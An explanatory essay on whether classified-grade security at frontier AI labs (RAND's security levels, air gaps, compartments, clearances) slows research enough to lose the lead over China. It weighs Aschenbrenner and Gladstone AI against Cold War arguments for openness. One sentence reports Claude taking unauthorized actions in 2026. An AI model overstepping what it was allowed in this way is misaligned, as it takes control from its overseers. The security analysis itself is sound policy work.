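# Does classified-grade security slow AI research enough to lose the lead it protects?

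## What classified-grade security would change in an AI lab

A frontier project is a company's or government's effort to build AI models at or near the best that exist. Its lead over rivals rests partly on files and know-how that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The strongest defense is classified-grade security, the protection governments give their most secret programs. It includes disconnected networks, guarded rooms, vetted staff and strict limits on who may learn what. These measures also slow research, so they use up some of the lead they are meant to protect. The question is how much, and whether a guarded project would fall behind rivals who accept more risk and move faster. Companies already make this trade on a small scale. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the security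 guarding its model weights", as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The delay also made room for work on the model's alignment, so security accounts for only part of it.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), focuses on them because the file is the product of nearly everything expensive that goes into a model, from computing power to data. A thief who copies it needs little more than hardware to run the model. But the file is also fairly easy to watch, because it takes up terabytes and a project can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. The second of the report's five security levels already bars weights from laptops, and the fourth adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave.

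Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, such as new model designs, ways of cleaning data at scale, and tricks for running a finished model at lower cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this kind of secret, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Yet an insight worth years of work may fit into a few sentences, and it is stored in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

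A stolen insight helps with every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, but it doesn't provide a model the thief can run immediately.

A project protects weights mostly by restricting machines, but to protect insights it has to restrict where people work, whom they talk to and what they carry home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect the highest levels of security to conflict with productivity more over insights than over weights.

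### Leads, slowdowns and the five levels

A lead is the time, in months, that a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A slowdown is the fraction by which security measures reduce a project's rate of progress. If a project is six months ahead of a rival that moves at the same speed, and then adopts measures that slow it by 25 percent, its lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and is gone after 24 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L/s* months under a slowdown of *s*, as long as nobody steals anything and the rival's pace stays the same. These figures are invented, and the dispute is about the real values of *L* and *s*.

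The slowdown a project must accept depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
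| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 are the classified-grade levels. SL4 addresses routine espionage, meaning operations of a size that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 addresses attacks on the handful of targets that such a state wants most, and RAND calls for model weights at this level to have protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented intelligence. The assurance is weaker at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers, than at SL3, where it "can likely thwart" them.

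Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on the same five attackers. Each level includes all the measures below it and builds on the matching protections for weights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A project can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

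### A researcher's day at ISL2, ISL4 and ISL5

Most of the insight measures are forms of compartmentalization, or dividing work so that each person learns only what their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show its effect by following one request through every level of security. Dr. Chen, a researcher at an imaginary AI company, is deciding which training data her team should collect next. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors use, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data. With no security, she sends a message, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read.

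At ISL2, she works much as she would at any careful technology company. Her laptop is encrypted, her browser extensions come from an approved list, and she may not send sensitive results by text message or personal email. She can still work remotely and use an AI coding assistant hosted by another company. To get the recipe, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary of what she needs. Only managers' judgment and office custom limit what the teams share.

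ISL3, the intermediate level, replaces custom with formal rules. Each compartment gets a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software logs everything that passes between compartments. Staff can no longer use personal devices or USB drives for research. Staff review outside software packages one by one and freeze them at approved versions.

At ISL4, Chen may have to leave her phone and watch in a locker and pass a fingerprint or other biometric check to enter. The building has no Wi-Fi. The production systems that run the most sensitive work are air-gapped, meaning they are completely disconnected from outside networks, and data moves in and out only by tightly controlled routes. She can no longer use her cloud-hosted coding assistant. No one can open the most sensitive material alone, so her request for a summary needs approval from two authorized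 people. The summary arrives with a hidden marker that identifies her copy, and her computer tags every document she derives from it and blocks its export. Security staff may also plant slightly altered recipes so that they can trace a leaked version to its source. This would seem to need some care, because small settings can decide whether an experiment works.

Some rules also apply outside the office. Guards may search a researcher's bag when she leaves. She can connect from home only if her home is an approved fixed location, and she can never connect from a hotel. She needs advance approval for international trips, and reviewers read her papers and blog posts before publication. If she handles top-sensitivity material, she must also report relationships that could expose her to pressure.

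At ISL5, a researcher works in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the most secret work. She may not discuss her research anywhere else, so she can no longer work remotely. Everyone with access holds a clearance from a single national system, which in an American project would exclude most foreign colleagues. Staff in the top compartments belong to only one, and moving to another requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. The company might also require her to live on site, which RAND lists as a possibility, or next door.

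She no longer knows who works on the recipe. Her question goes to administrators who are allowed to see that a request exists but not its technical content. Two researchers on the other side write the summary, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it on a storage device to a handover point, and someone wipes the device afterward.

At ISL2 and above, Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe. As the level rises, more people handle her question, which makes asking a second one more work. The scenario shows which steps would take time but doesn't estimate how long they would take.

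### Four sources of delay

The measures that touch daily research fall into four groups, and each slows work by a different route.

| Source of delay | Added at ISL3 | Added at ISL4 | Added at ISL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gaps | Networks split into zones; no USB drives | Production systems for sensitive insights cut off from the internet; no Wi-Fi | Top insights only in fully isolated environments; transfers on physical media under a two-person rule |
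| Compartments | Codewords, access lists, monitored transfers | Separate encryption keys; two-person access; few or no shared databases | No staff who work across top compartments; separate suppliers for each |
| Restricted tools | Reviewed and frozen software packages; no personal devices | No AI code assistants hosted elsewhere; no outside devices in secure areas | Only systems software with a mathematical proof of correctness, for sensitive workloads |
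| Reduced outside contact | Background screening of new hires | Travel approval, publication review, relationship reporting, remote work from fixed sites only | Cleared staff, no remote work, stricter travel limits, possible on-site living |

An air gap makes researchers wait for anything that comes from outside. The fullest plan for one comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts model development, training and internal use on a single air-gapped network, which may link several sites, including city offices, through encrypted lines. Everyone who uses the network works in a "Red Zone", a secure area built to the applicable parts of the American government's SCIF standards. All outside data waits in a holding area until automated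 checks and a human reviewer have cleared it.

Inside that network, the weights sit in even more isolated enclaves, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth stops a thief from sending the weights out even if other defenses fail. The limit also applies to the project's own traffic, so any larger transfer between enclaves has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they list the problem as an open question.

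Compartments slow the movement of ideas inside a project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out the ban on staff working across compartments as particularly hard for AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A project can reduce the effect by separating areas of work that have little to share, but it must then know in advance which ideas researchers will need to combine.

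The ISL4 rule on coding assistants covers only services that send data to an outside vendor. A frontier project that runs its own model inside the protected network could keep its assistant, and Thiergart and colleagues allow AI models to conduct research experiments there, in confined environments away from the weights. The restrictions on tools more heavily affect projects that depend on somebody else's models, and the use of the many small open-source packages that AI researchers download with little thought.

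Reducing outside contact would limit both the conversations staff can have and the people the project can hire. Requiring clearances shrinks the pool of candidates, and requiring staff to live beside the laboratory would presumably shrink it further, since few AI researchers joined the field expecting military conditions.

Other items on RAND's lists, such as radio shielding, perimeter sensors and noise generators at the windows, mainly add expense and construction time rather than interrupt daily work. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the security was worth the lost productivity.

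### What companies can reach alone

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that companies can reach the first three insight levels on their own. ISL1 and ISL2 match ordinary good practice, and many AI developers may already follow most of it. ISL3 brings noticeable friction, but defense contractors and other regulated firms already follow comparable rules. For ISL4 and ISL5, a company would probably need partners in the national security community, because it cannot issue government clearances itself. A hardened facility can take years to design, build and accredit, so RAND advises any developer that might one day want these levels to start work on buildings, vetting and suppliers now.

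In 2024, RAND judged that securing model weights to SL5 was "currently not possible" for anyone, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. That judgment is becoming outdated, because RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, with one-way data links and mathematically verified protocols. The design is for sites that run trained models. These are easier to protect than a laboratory where hundreds of people develop the next model.

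According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current security at frontier companies falls short of SL5 and, on the default path, will probably not reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. The group wants American companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, so that they don't have to bear its full burden sooner. Much of the preparation would still have to be done years ahead, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be enough against a top intelligence service. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the United States pay for the missing pieces through a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The program is meant to make SL5 available to government and industry if it becomes strategically important,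 without committing either to use it.

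## The case that the slowdown is worth paying

Supporters of classified-grade security start from the fact that a rival who can copy the leader's files does not have to repeat the leader's research. If a foreign intelligence service can take whatever a frontier project discovers, they argue, working faster helps the thief as much as the project, and the project loses little by giving up some speed for protection.

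Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him earlier that year, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year, close to the rate RAND later reported. He reasoned that if American companies kept several years of these methods secret, their advantage could equal having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought American export controls on AI chips perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese companies. On these rough figures, poor security at the laboratories gives away a larger advantage than the export controls protect.

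### Ninety percent against zero

Aschenbrenner then answers the complaint that security would slow American research too much. If security slowed research by 10 percent, he argues, a country's edge would still grow at 90 percent of the old speed. Without security, research would move at full speed, but the edge wouldn't grow at all because a rival would learn everything the country learned.

He offers the 10 percent figure only as an illustration and doesn't derive it. The measures he wants include air-gapped data centers, SCIFs for all research staff, constant monitoring of employees, and approval from several people before any code runs. The last of these might slow research by more than 10 percent by itself, because researchers would have to wait for their colleagues' approval.

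The comparison also holds only if thieves would otherwise take nearly everything, the security stops them, and the rival would be much slower on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival working alone makes half as much progress in a year as an unguarded American project. A guarded project, 10 percent slower, would add 4.8 months to its lead each year, while an unguarded project that lost everything would add none. But if theft erased only a tenth of the lead the unguarded project gained each year, that project would add 5.4 months, more than the guarded one. And if the rival alone could manage 95 percent of the unguarded pace, the guarded project would lose more than half a month of its lead every year.

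### How much China takes and how much it needs

Harris and Harris (2025), of the AI and national security consultancy Gladstone AI, make the strongest claims about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews, including with special forces operators and researchers at the top AI companies. Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and they advise assuming that Beijing already knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. American agencies can't legally spy on American companies, so the Chinese military might learn of an advance before the American military does. In their worst case, China waits until a company has nearly built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task,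 then copies the model, sabotages the company's data centers and finishes the work itself.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets. But documented cases show how easy theft can be. According to an American indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, a Google engineer pasted confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account.

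If theft were nearly total, though, Chinese models should be about as good as American ones, unless something else held them back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is modest but not zero. Supporters of the argument can reply that China has the methods but lacks the chips to use them fully.

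Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes China's closeness in AI to its companies' talent, their access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centers, and distillation, none of which requires stolen weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on answers collected on a large scale from a rival's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six Chinese firms targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way, according to American agencies. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation as long as a company sells access to the model. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. However, Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, and companies have little reason to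 disclose thefts from themselves.

Harris and Harris also provide evidence that China can move quickly without stealing. They call its labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage." DeepSeek, one of those labs, made its training more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques, which it published. In January 2025, its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on many important benchmarks. Aschenbrenner had expected China to get stuck when it ran out of training text, unless it obtained American breakthroughs. DeepSeek's progress makes such a stall look less likely, although outsiders can't rule out that stolen ideas helped.

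Theft can do harm even when the rival is already capable. Harris and Harris point out that a thief who adds stolen discoveries to its own can end up ahead of its victim, so total theft could do more than erase the victim's lead. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the victim may keep some advantage after a model is stolen. Modern models do better when they use more computing power on a question, so an owner with more chips than the thief could get better results from the same weights.

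Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi's agreement in 1940 not to publish measurements that pointed to graphite as a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. German physicists made an error in their own measurement, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb project. But withholding the result took almost no time away from Fermi's research, and the leading AI companies had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024. The example is better evidence for withholding results than for guarded rooms and air gaps.

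### Whether the security would hold

A company could accept the slowdown and still lose its secrets. Aschenbrenner writes that spies have already reached air-gapped atomic facilities and 22 million American security clearance files. A security expert told him that even if a private company made an all-out effort to protect its model weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something like a government project.

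He replies that companies only have to stay ahead of the effort China is making at the time, which he thought was still far below its maximum. He also points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though their employees could give away the most valuable secrets in an hour's conversation. Only a few dozen people at a lab may need the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet and watch them closely. This is a good argument for the middle levels of security, which RAND thinks companies can reach alone, but it gives little evidence about whether SL5 would work.

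Harris and Harris acknowledge that strict security has drawbacks, and write that falling behind China because of burdensome rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft. A senior researcher told them that well over half the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. Chinese intelligence can pressure these researchers through their relatives, so strict vetting would exclude some of the most capable staff. Moving the work away from cities, where spies can hide easily, would make recruitment harder, and close surveillance would frustrate the people who came.

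Their remedies include government support for tools that make secure work easier, faster security clearances, and wider use of an existing program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. They also suspect that many of the best researchers would put up with the conditions because they see the work as a calling. This may be true, but they don't estimate how many would join or how much research the project would lose.

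### Why companies might not pay alone

Aschenbrenner describes security as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company gains by leaving a burden to others and all of them end up worse off. In a simple game that illustrates this, two American companies compete for customers worth 10 points. If they move at the same speed, they get 5 points each. If only one guards its secrets, it slows down by 10 percent and gets 2 points, while the other gets 8. If both guard their secrets, the country keeps its lead and each company gets 2 points on top of its 5. If either one doesn't, China steals that company's secrets and the country loses its lead.

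| | Company B guards its secrets | Company B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A guards its secrets** | A 7, B 7; lead kept | A 2, B 8; lead lost |
| **Company A does not** | A 8, B 2; lead lost | A 5, B 5; lead lost |

Whatever B does, A gets more points by leaving its secrets unguarded. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 5 points. A rule requiring both to guard their secrets would give them 7 each. The game assumes that robbing one company is nearly as useful as robbing both, which is plausible because, by Amodei's account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

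The outcome changes if the companies care more about the national lead. If it were worth 4 extra points to each of them, both would get 9 by guarding their secrets, and neither would gain by stopping. They would still need to trust each other, since a company that guarded its secrets alone would get only 2. Opponents of regulation in effect believe that companies are in this position. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) describes and rejects their argument that companies don't need burdensome rules because they already want to avoid disasters and Chinese domination. But a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he thought OpenAI's leaders expected only a light penalty for bad security and feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it. He stressed that this was a guess.

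Anthropic made some sacrifices alone in 2026. After its Claude model took unauthorized actions, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, which is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. This suggests that a company will make some sacrifices without a rule, at least for a while and when it has other reasons to slow down.

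In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) prefers coordination, arguing that companies that slowed down together could gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. The same reasoning supports a common security rule, which would stop American companies from gaining an advantage over one another through weaker security. The rule would not slow China, however, so the case for it depends on what China can do without stolen secrets.

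### Starting before it is urgent

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to demand extreme security eventually, perhaps when superintelligence is very close. A project that had done nothing until then would have to either carry on and let China copy the result, or wait for the security work to finish and risk losing its lead. Tightening security gradually would let a project fix problems along the way and lose less research time.

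An expert who works with frontier companies told Harris and Harris that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and require massive investment. SL5 would almost certainly need entirely new data centers. If a project with a lead of 6 to 12 months stopped to wait for SL4, it would lose the whole lead. Working at 90 percent speed for three years would set it back 3.6 months.

Starting early also means living with the restrictions for longer. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive than Aschenbrenner thought, researchers could spend years in guarded rooms to protect models that matter little. But much of the time needed to set up this security goes to buildings, chips and suppliers, which a project can prepare without changing its researchers' daily work. The case for building early is therefore stronger than the case for compartmentalizing early. Aschenbrenner would want some compartments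 early too, because he believed the companies were already developing and leaking the insights behind future models.

### What a longer lead would buy

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs more than the slight lead some people expect it to keep even if secrets leak, because a lead of one or two months leaves no room for caution. With a lead of one to two years, a project could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the most dangerous stage, or stop to deal with a new weapon that its AI had made possible. He also thinks China may be able to build larger data centers and may take fewer precautions, so it could win even if a stolen model only brought it level with the United States. Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the model too.

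Anthropic agrees that a close race would push companies to release models with fewer safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028. To get there, it proposes tighter chip controls and action against distillation, rather than classified-grade security at the labs.

A longer lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No American lead is that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If China refused one, Lifland would want the United States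 to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. Preventing theft would help with that plan too, because a longer lead would allow slower development.

### Security and the forecasts since 2024

In 2024, Aschenbrenner compared the labs' security to a random startup's. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best protection, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Harris and Harris found some improvement by April 2025, though not enough to stop Chinese operations. By November 2026, labs were hiring from American intelligence agencies (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

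The following month, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) described security reviews that the *Financial Times* had cited. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 for weights, short of the levels RAND designed to defend against state agencies. The startup comparison no longer seems fair, but Aschenbrenner's main complaint still holds.

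His forecast of theft is harder to judge. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which meant by June 2026 at the latest. Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, but distillation and access to American chips may explain much of that, and a successful theft of ideas might leave no public trace.

He was more cautious about the theft of weights, which he thought did not matter much in 2024. He feared theft once a model could automate AI research, because a thief could immediately use it to develop the next model. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors.

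## The case that secrecy forfeits the lead

Opponents of classified-grade security doubt that a guarded project would keep its lead long enough for its security to do any good. They favor security by accomplishment, the view that a country stays ahead by advancing faster, not by hiding what it knows. They argue that secrets leak anyway, so guarding them gains little time. They also argue that research moves fastest when people exchange ideas freely, so secrecy slows it considerably, and that rivals without the same restrictions catch up in the meantime.

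### Scientists who had worked in secret

Much of the argument comes from people who had worked inside American military secrecy. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, traces it to 1945, when the Tolman Committee advised the government on which scientific results to release from the Manhattan Project, the Second World War effort to build the atomic bomb. The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long term. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would weaken the country disastrously perhaps twenty years later.

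A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, took the argument further. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members included Edward Teller, who had directed the development of the hydrogen bomb. The task force concluded that the Pentagon could profitably cut the amount of technical information it classified by perhaps 90 percent. It also considered complete openness, and noted that the United States might gain more than it lost, even if no other country did the same. But the members agreed that this was "not a practical proposal at the present time", mainly because they thought Americans would not accept it. They also listed information that should stay secret, such as the detailed plans for operating missile submarines.

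The phrase "security by accomplishment" comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after its panel's chair, the physicist Dale Corson. American officials were alarmed at how much technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. Shortly before a conference in San Diego, Pentagon officials warned speakers that their unclassified talks might break export rules, and more than 150 of the 626 planned papers were withdrawn, according to the report.

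The panel had 19 members, including a former director of the National Security Agency, and received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies. It found that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of American technology, and that a significant part of this was damaging. The panel still preferred accomplishment to secrecy because it believed American industry could turn new ideas into products faster than the country's adversaries could. President Reagan later cited Corson in a directive that seemed to keep fundamental research as unrestricted as possible, although it reflected the panel's advice imperfectly, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012).

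### How long a secret lasts

Seitz's task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, before rivals learn it through spying, their own discoveries or other means. It warned against relying on more than one year for anything vital. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Britain and China soon developed hydrogen weapons, despite elaborate American and Soviet efforts to keep the technology secret. Writing more bluntly in Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* in 1982, Teller called it useless to try to keep secrets from the Soviets for more than a year and proposed releasing nearly all classified material after that. These were experienced people's judgments, but nobody had measured how long secrets lasted.

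Independent discovery can be very fast when several groups are close to the same result. Quist recounts that in the spring of 1939, scientists in three countries worked out roughly how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, within a few weeks of one another. The Corson report adds that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists. After the first atomic bomb exploded, other governments knew that they could build one too. AI companies reveal the same kind of information whenever they sell a new model. OpenAI had shown what its o1 model could do before DeepSeek matched it.

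But a secret that lasts a year is worth much more in AI than it was in weapons research. A rival that did no research of its own and received every American discovery exactly one year late would always be a year behind, however slowly the Americans worked. A year is at least as long as the whole American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. So the estimates by Seitz's task force and Teller do not show that secrecy is pointless for AI. It would be pointless if AI secrets usually leaked within weeks, or if rivals could make most of the discoveries themselves. Better security could fix the leaks but not the independent discovery, which DeepSeek's progress suggests is a real problem.

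Some secrets also last longer than others. Teller thought that any secret someone could give away in a few sentences would not last long, but that companies had protected complicated know-how for long periods. Seitz's task force similarly wanted the Pentagon to focus secrecy on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and to leave most early research open.

By this standard, model weights are among the easier AI secrets to keep, and a single idea for a better training method is among the hardest. A project could share all these physicists' views on leaks and still protect its weights at SL5, but it would have more reason to doubt that protecting its insights at ISL5 was worth the trouble.

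### What free exchange adds

According to the Corson report, openness exposes new ideas to the best critics in the world, so scientists find mistakes sooner and are less likely to follow wrong paths. They can also borrow methods from unrelated fields. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) was especially concerned about "cherished errors", mistakes that powerful people want to protect for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Outsiders can attack these errors in journals and at meetings when the science is open, but in a secret project the argument usually turns into a political fight that the more powerful side wins.

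Suppose the head of an AI lab has spent much of the year's computing budget on a training method that doesn't work. If everyone else allowed to see the results reports to that person, the mistake could go uncorrected for a long time.

Supporters of openness also had historical examples. Seitz's task force believed that the 1946 decision to release wartime research had greatly increased the American lead in microwave electronics and computing. Research on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. The task force doubted that transistors would have developed as successfully in secret, and the Corson panel later said the free spread of information about them had helped create American superiority in electronics and computers.

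In an essay in *Reason*, Teller wrote that the Soviets were probably ahead in the military areas that America kept secret, while America was ahead in high-technology industries, where attempts to hide its progress only slowed it down. He had earlier used the example of fusion power in *Kicking the Secrecy Habit* (1973). The United States opened its research on magnetic fusion in 1958, after a Soviet physicist revealed part of his country's work. By 1973, the most promising reactor design was the Russian tokamak, which American scientists could study because the Soviets had developed it in the open. Teller's essay in *Reason* doesn't single out computing, but Dyson's *Secrecy versus Openness* names it among the fields where the United States chose openness and Teller seems to have been right.

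These comparisons can't show how much of the difference was due to secrecy. Computer companies had a huge commercial market and many competitors, while nuclear weapons had a single customer. Teller's claim that the Soviets were ahead in military technology was also his own estimate, made in an essay that called for new defensive weapons.

A more direct reply is that the leading AI companies, as Aschenbrenner noted, already publish little. They have therefore given up, for commercial reasons, much of the outside criticism and borrowing that the Corson panel valued, so moving their researchers into a SCIF would not cause that loss.

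They would still lose some of the exchange of ideas within their own lab. Quist notes that strict need-to-know rules can prevent a scientist from fully discussing a problem with a colleague who has the same clearance but belongs to another group. The project could also have trouble hiring. In 1970, the most secret American laboratories were finding it increasingly hard to recruit brilliant people, and one member of Seitz's task force predicted that within a decade the country's weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

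The damage may also take time to appear. Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a short time in a new organization created for an emergency, as in the Second World War, because its members have not yet learned to use secrecy to their own advantage. The Tolman Committee's warning covered twenty years, but Aschenbrenner has in mind a race that could be decided in a few. If he is right about the timing, much of the slow decline that these scientists feared would come too late to affect the result. Their argument is much stronger if the race lasts for decades. Some of the damage, such as delays at an air gap, would appear immediately in either case.

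### The leader's heavier bicycle

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones illustrated the third premise by comparing the United States to the front rider in a bicycle race, pushing into the wind while other countries ride in its shelter. He admitted that this gives them "a free lunch", but said that policies to stop them mean "we are also slowing down our own bike." In his comparison, extra equipment makes the bicycle heavier, and a leader who keeps worrying about the riders behind may forget to train and lose the race.

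The comparison explains why the burden is uneven. A follower has fewer secrets worth stealing, so it has less reason to spend time protecting them. But Jones was talking about university research, and he didn't estimate how much the security rules add to the burden. In a real race, riders who save energy behind the leader also often overtake near the finish. Harris and Harris fear a similar outcome if a thief combines stolen discoveries with its own.

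The American scientists who argued for security by accomplishment during the Cold War were comparing a fairly open country with a much more closed one. According to the Corson report, Soviet military research was so secretive and compartmentalized that information taken from American universities might not easily reach Soviet weapons designers. An American AI project at SL5, by contrast, might be more closed than some of its Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, which publish important techniques.

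A guarded project could read those publications too. An air gap delays incoming papers and code but need not block them. After American and Soviet scientists exchanged nuclear research at a conference in 1955, Seitz and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that America would struggle to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything it knew while it remained ignorant of their discoveries. If Chinese labs published their work and a guarded American lab did not, the imbalance would favor the Americans. That advantage would last only while the Chinese labs kept publishing, and they might stop if they took the lead.

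The premise is stronger when the rivals are other American companies. They could hire researchers who dislike working in a SCIF, and they would have a lighter security burden unless the same rule applied to everyone.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied much of this argument to AI in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 models for anyone to download. He argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from America's adversaries, who were good at espionage. A model could fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were far from able to prevent such a theft. Startups, universities and small businesses would lose access instead. He said America's strength was decentralized, open innovation, so closing its models would make the country less likely to lead. He wanted companies to work closely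 with the American government and its allies so that those governments could use new advances first.

Zuckerberg was probably right that most companies could not stop a determined state in 2024, but that doesn't show that far stronger security, such as SL4's limits on outgoing data, would fail. Publishing a model also gives it to every rival immediately, whereas a company that guards its model might keep it from them for at least a few months. Meta had a commercial reason to accept losing that time because, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, it did not depend on selling access to its models.

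Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. He was worried about safety rather than theft, so this change doesn't refute his argument about the American lead. It does show that even a company committed to openness may not want to release its most powerful systems.

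A company can keep its weights private, as most frontier companies do, and still oppose classified-grade security because it thinks air gaps and SCIFs would slow it down too much. Zuckerberg went further in 2024 and argued for releasing weights openly.

### The controls that Corson allowed

The Corson panel also accepted some secrecy. Its report recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four criteria. The panel wrote these with the Soviet Union in mind, but they can also be applied to frontier AI and China.

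| The panel's criterion | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications | Yes |
| It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Yes; training methods are production techniques |
| Losing it would give the rival a significant military advantage in the near term | Plausible for the weights of a very capable model; less clear for a single insight |
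| The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls | Doubtful for methods that Chinese labs already have; possible for the newest unpublished ones |

The newest models and methods could therefore qualify, but much of the knowledge inside an AI lab would not. The panel's example of a borderline field was microelectronics, where university research was beginning to merge with manufacturing.

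Even there, the panel proposed restrictions that were mild compared with ISL4 or ISL5. For borderline research, the government could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project and take 60 days to comment on a paper before publication. It wanted officials to consider classification only when government-supported research would clearly lead to military products within a short time.

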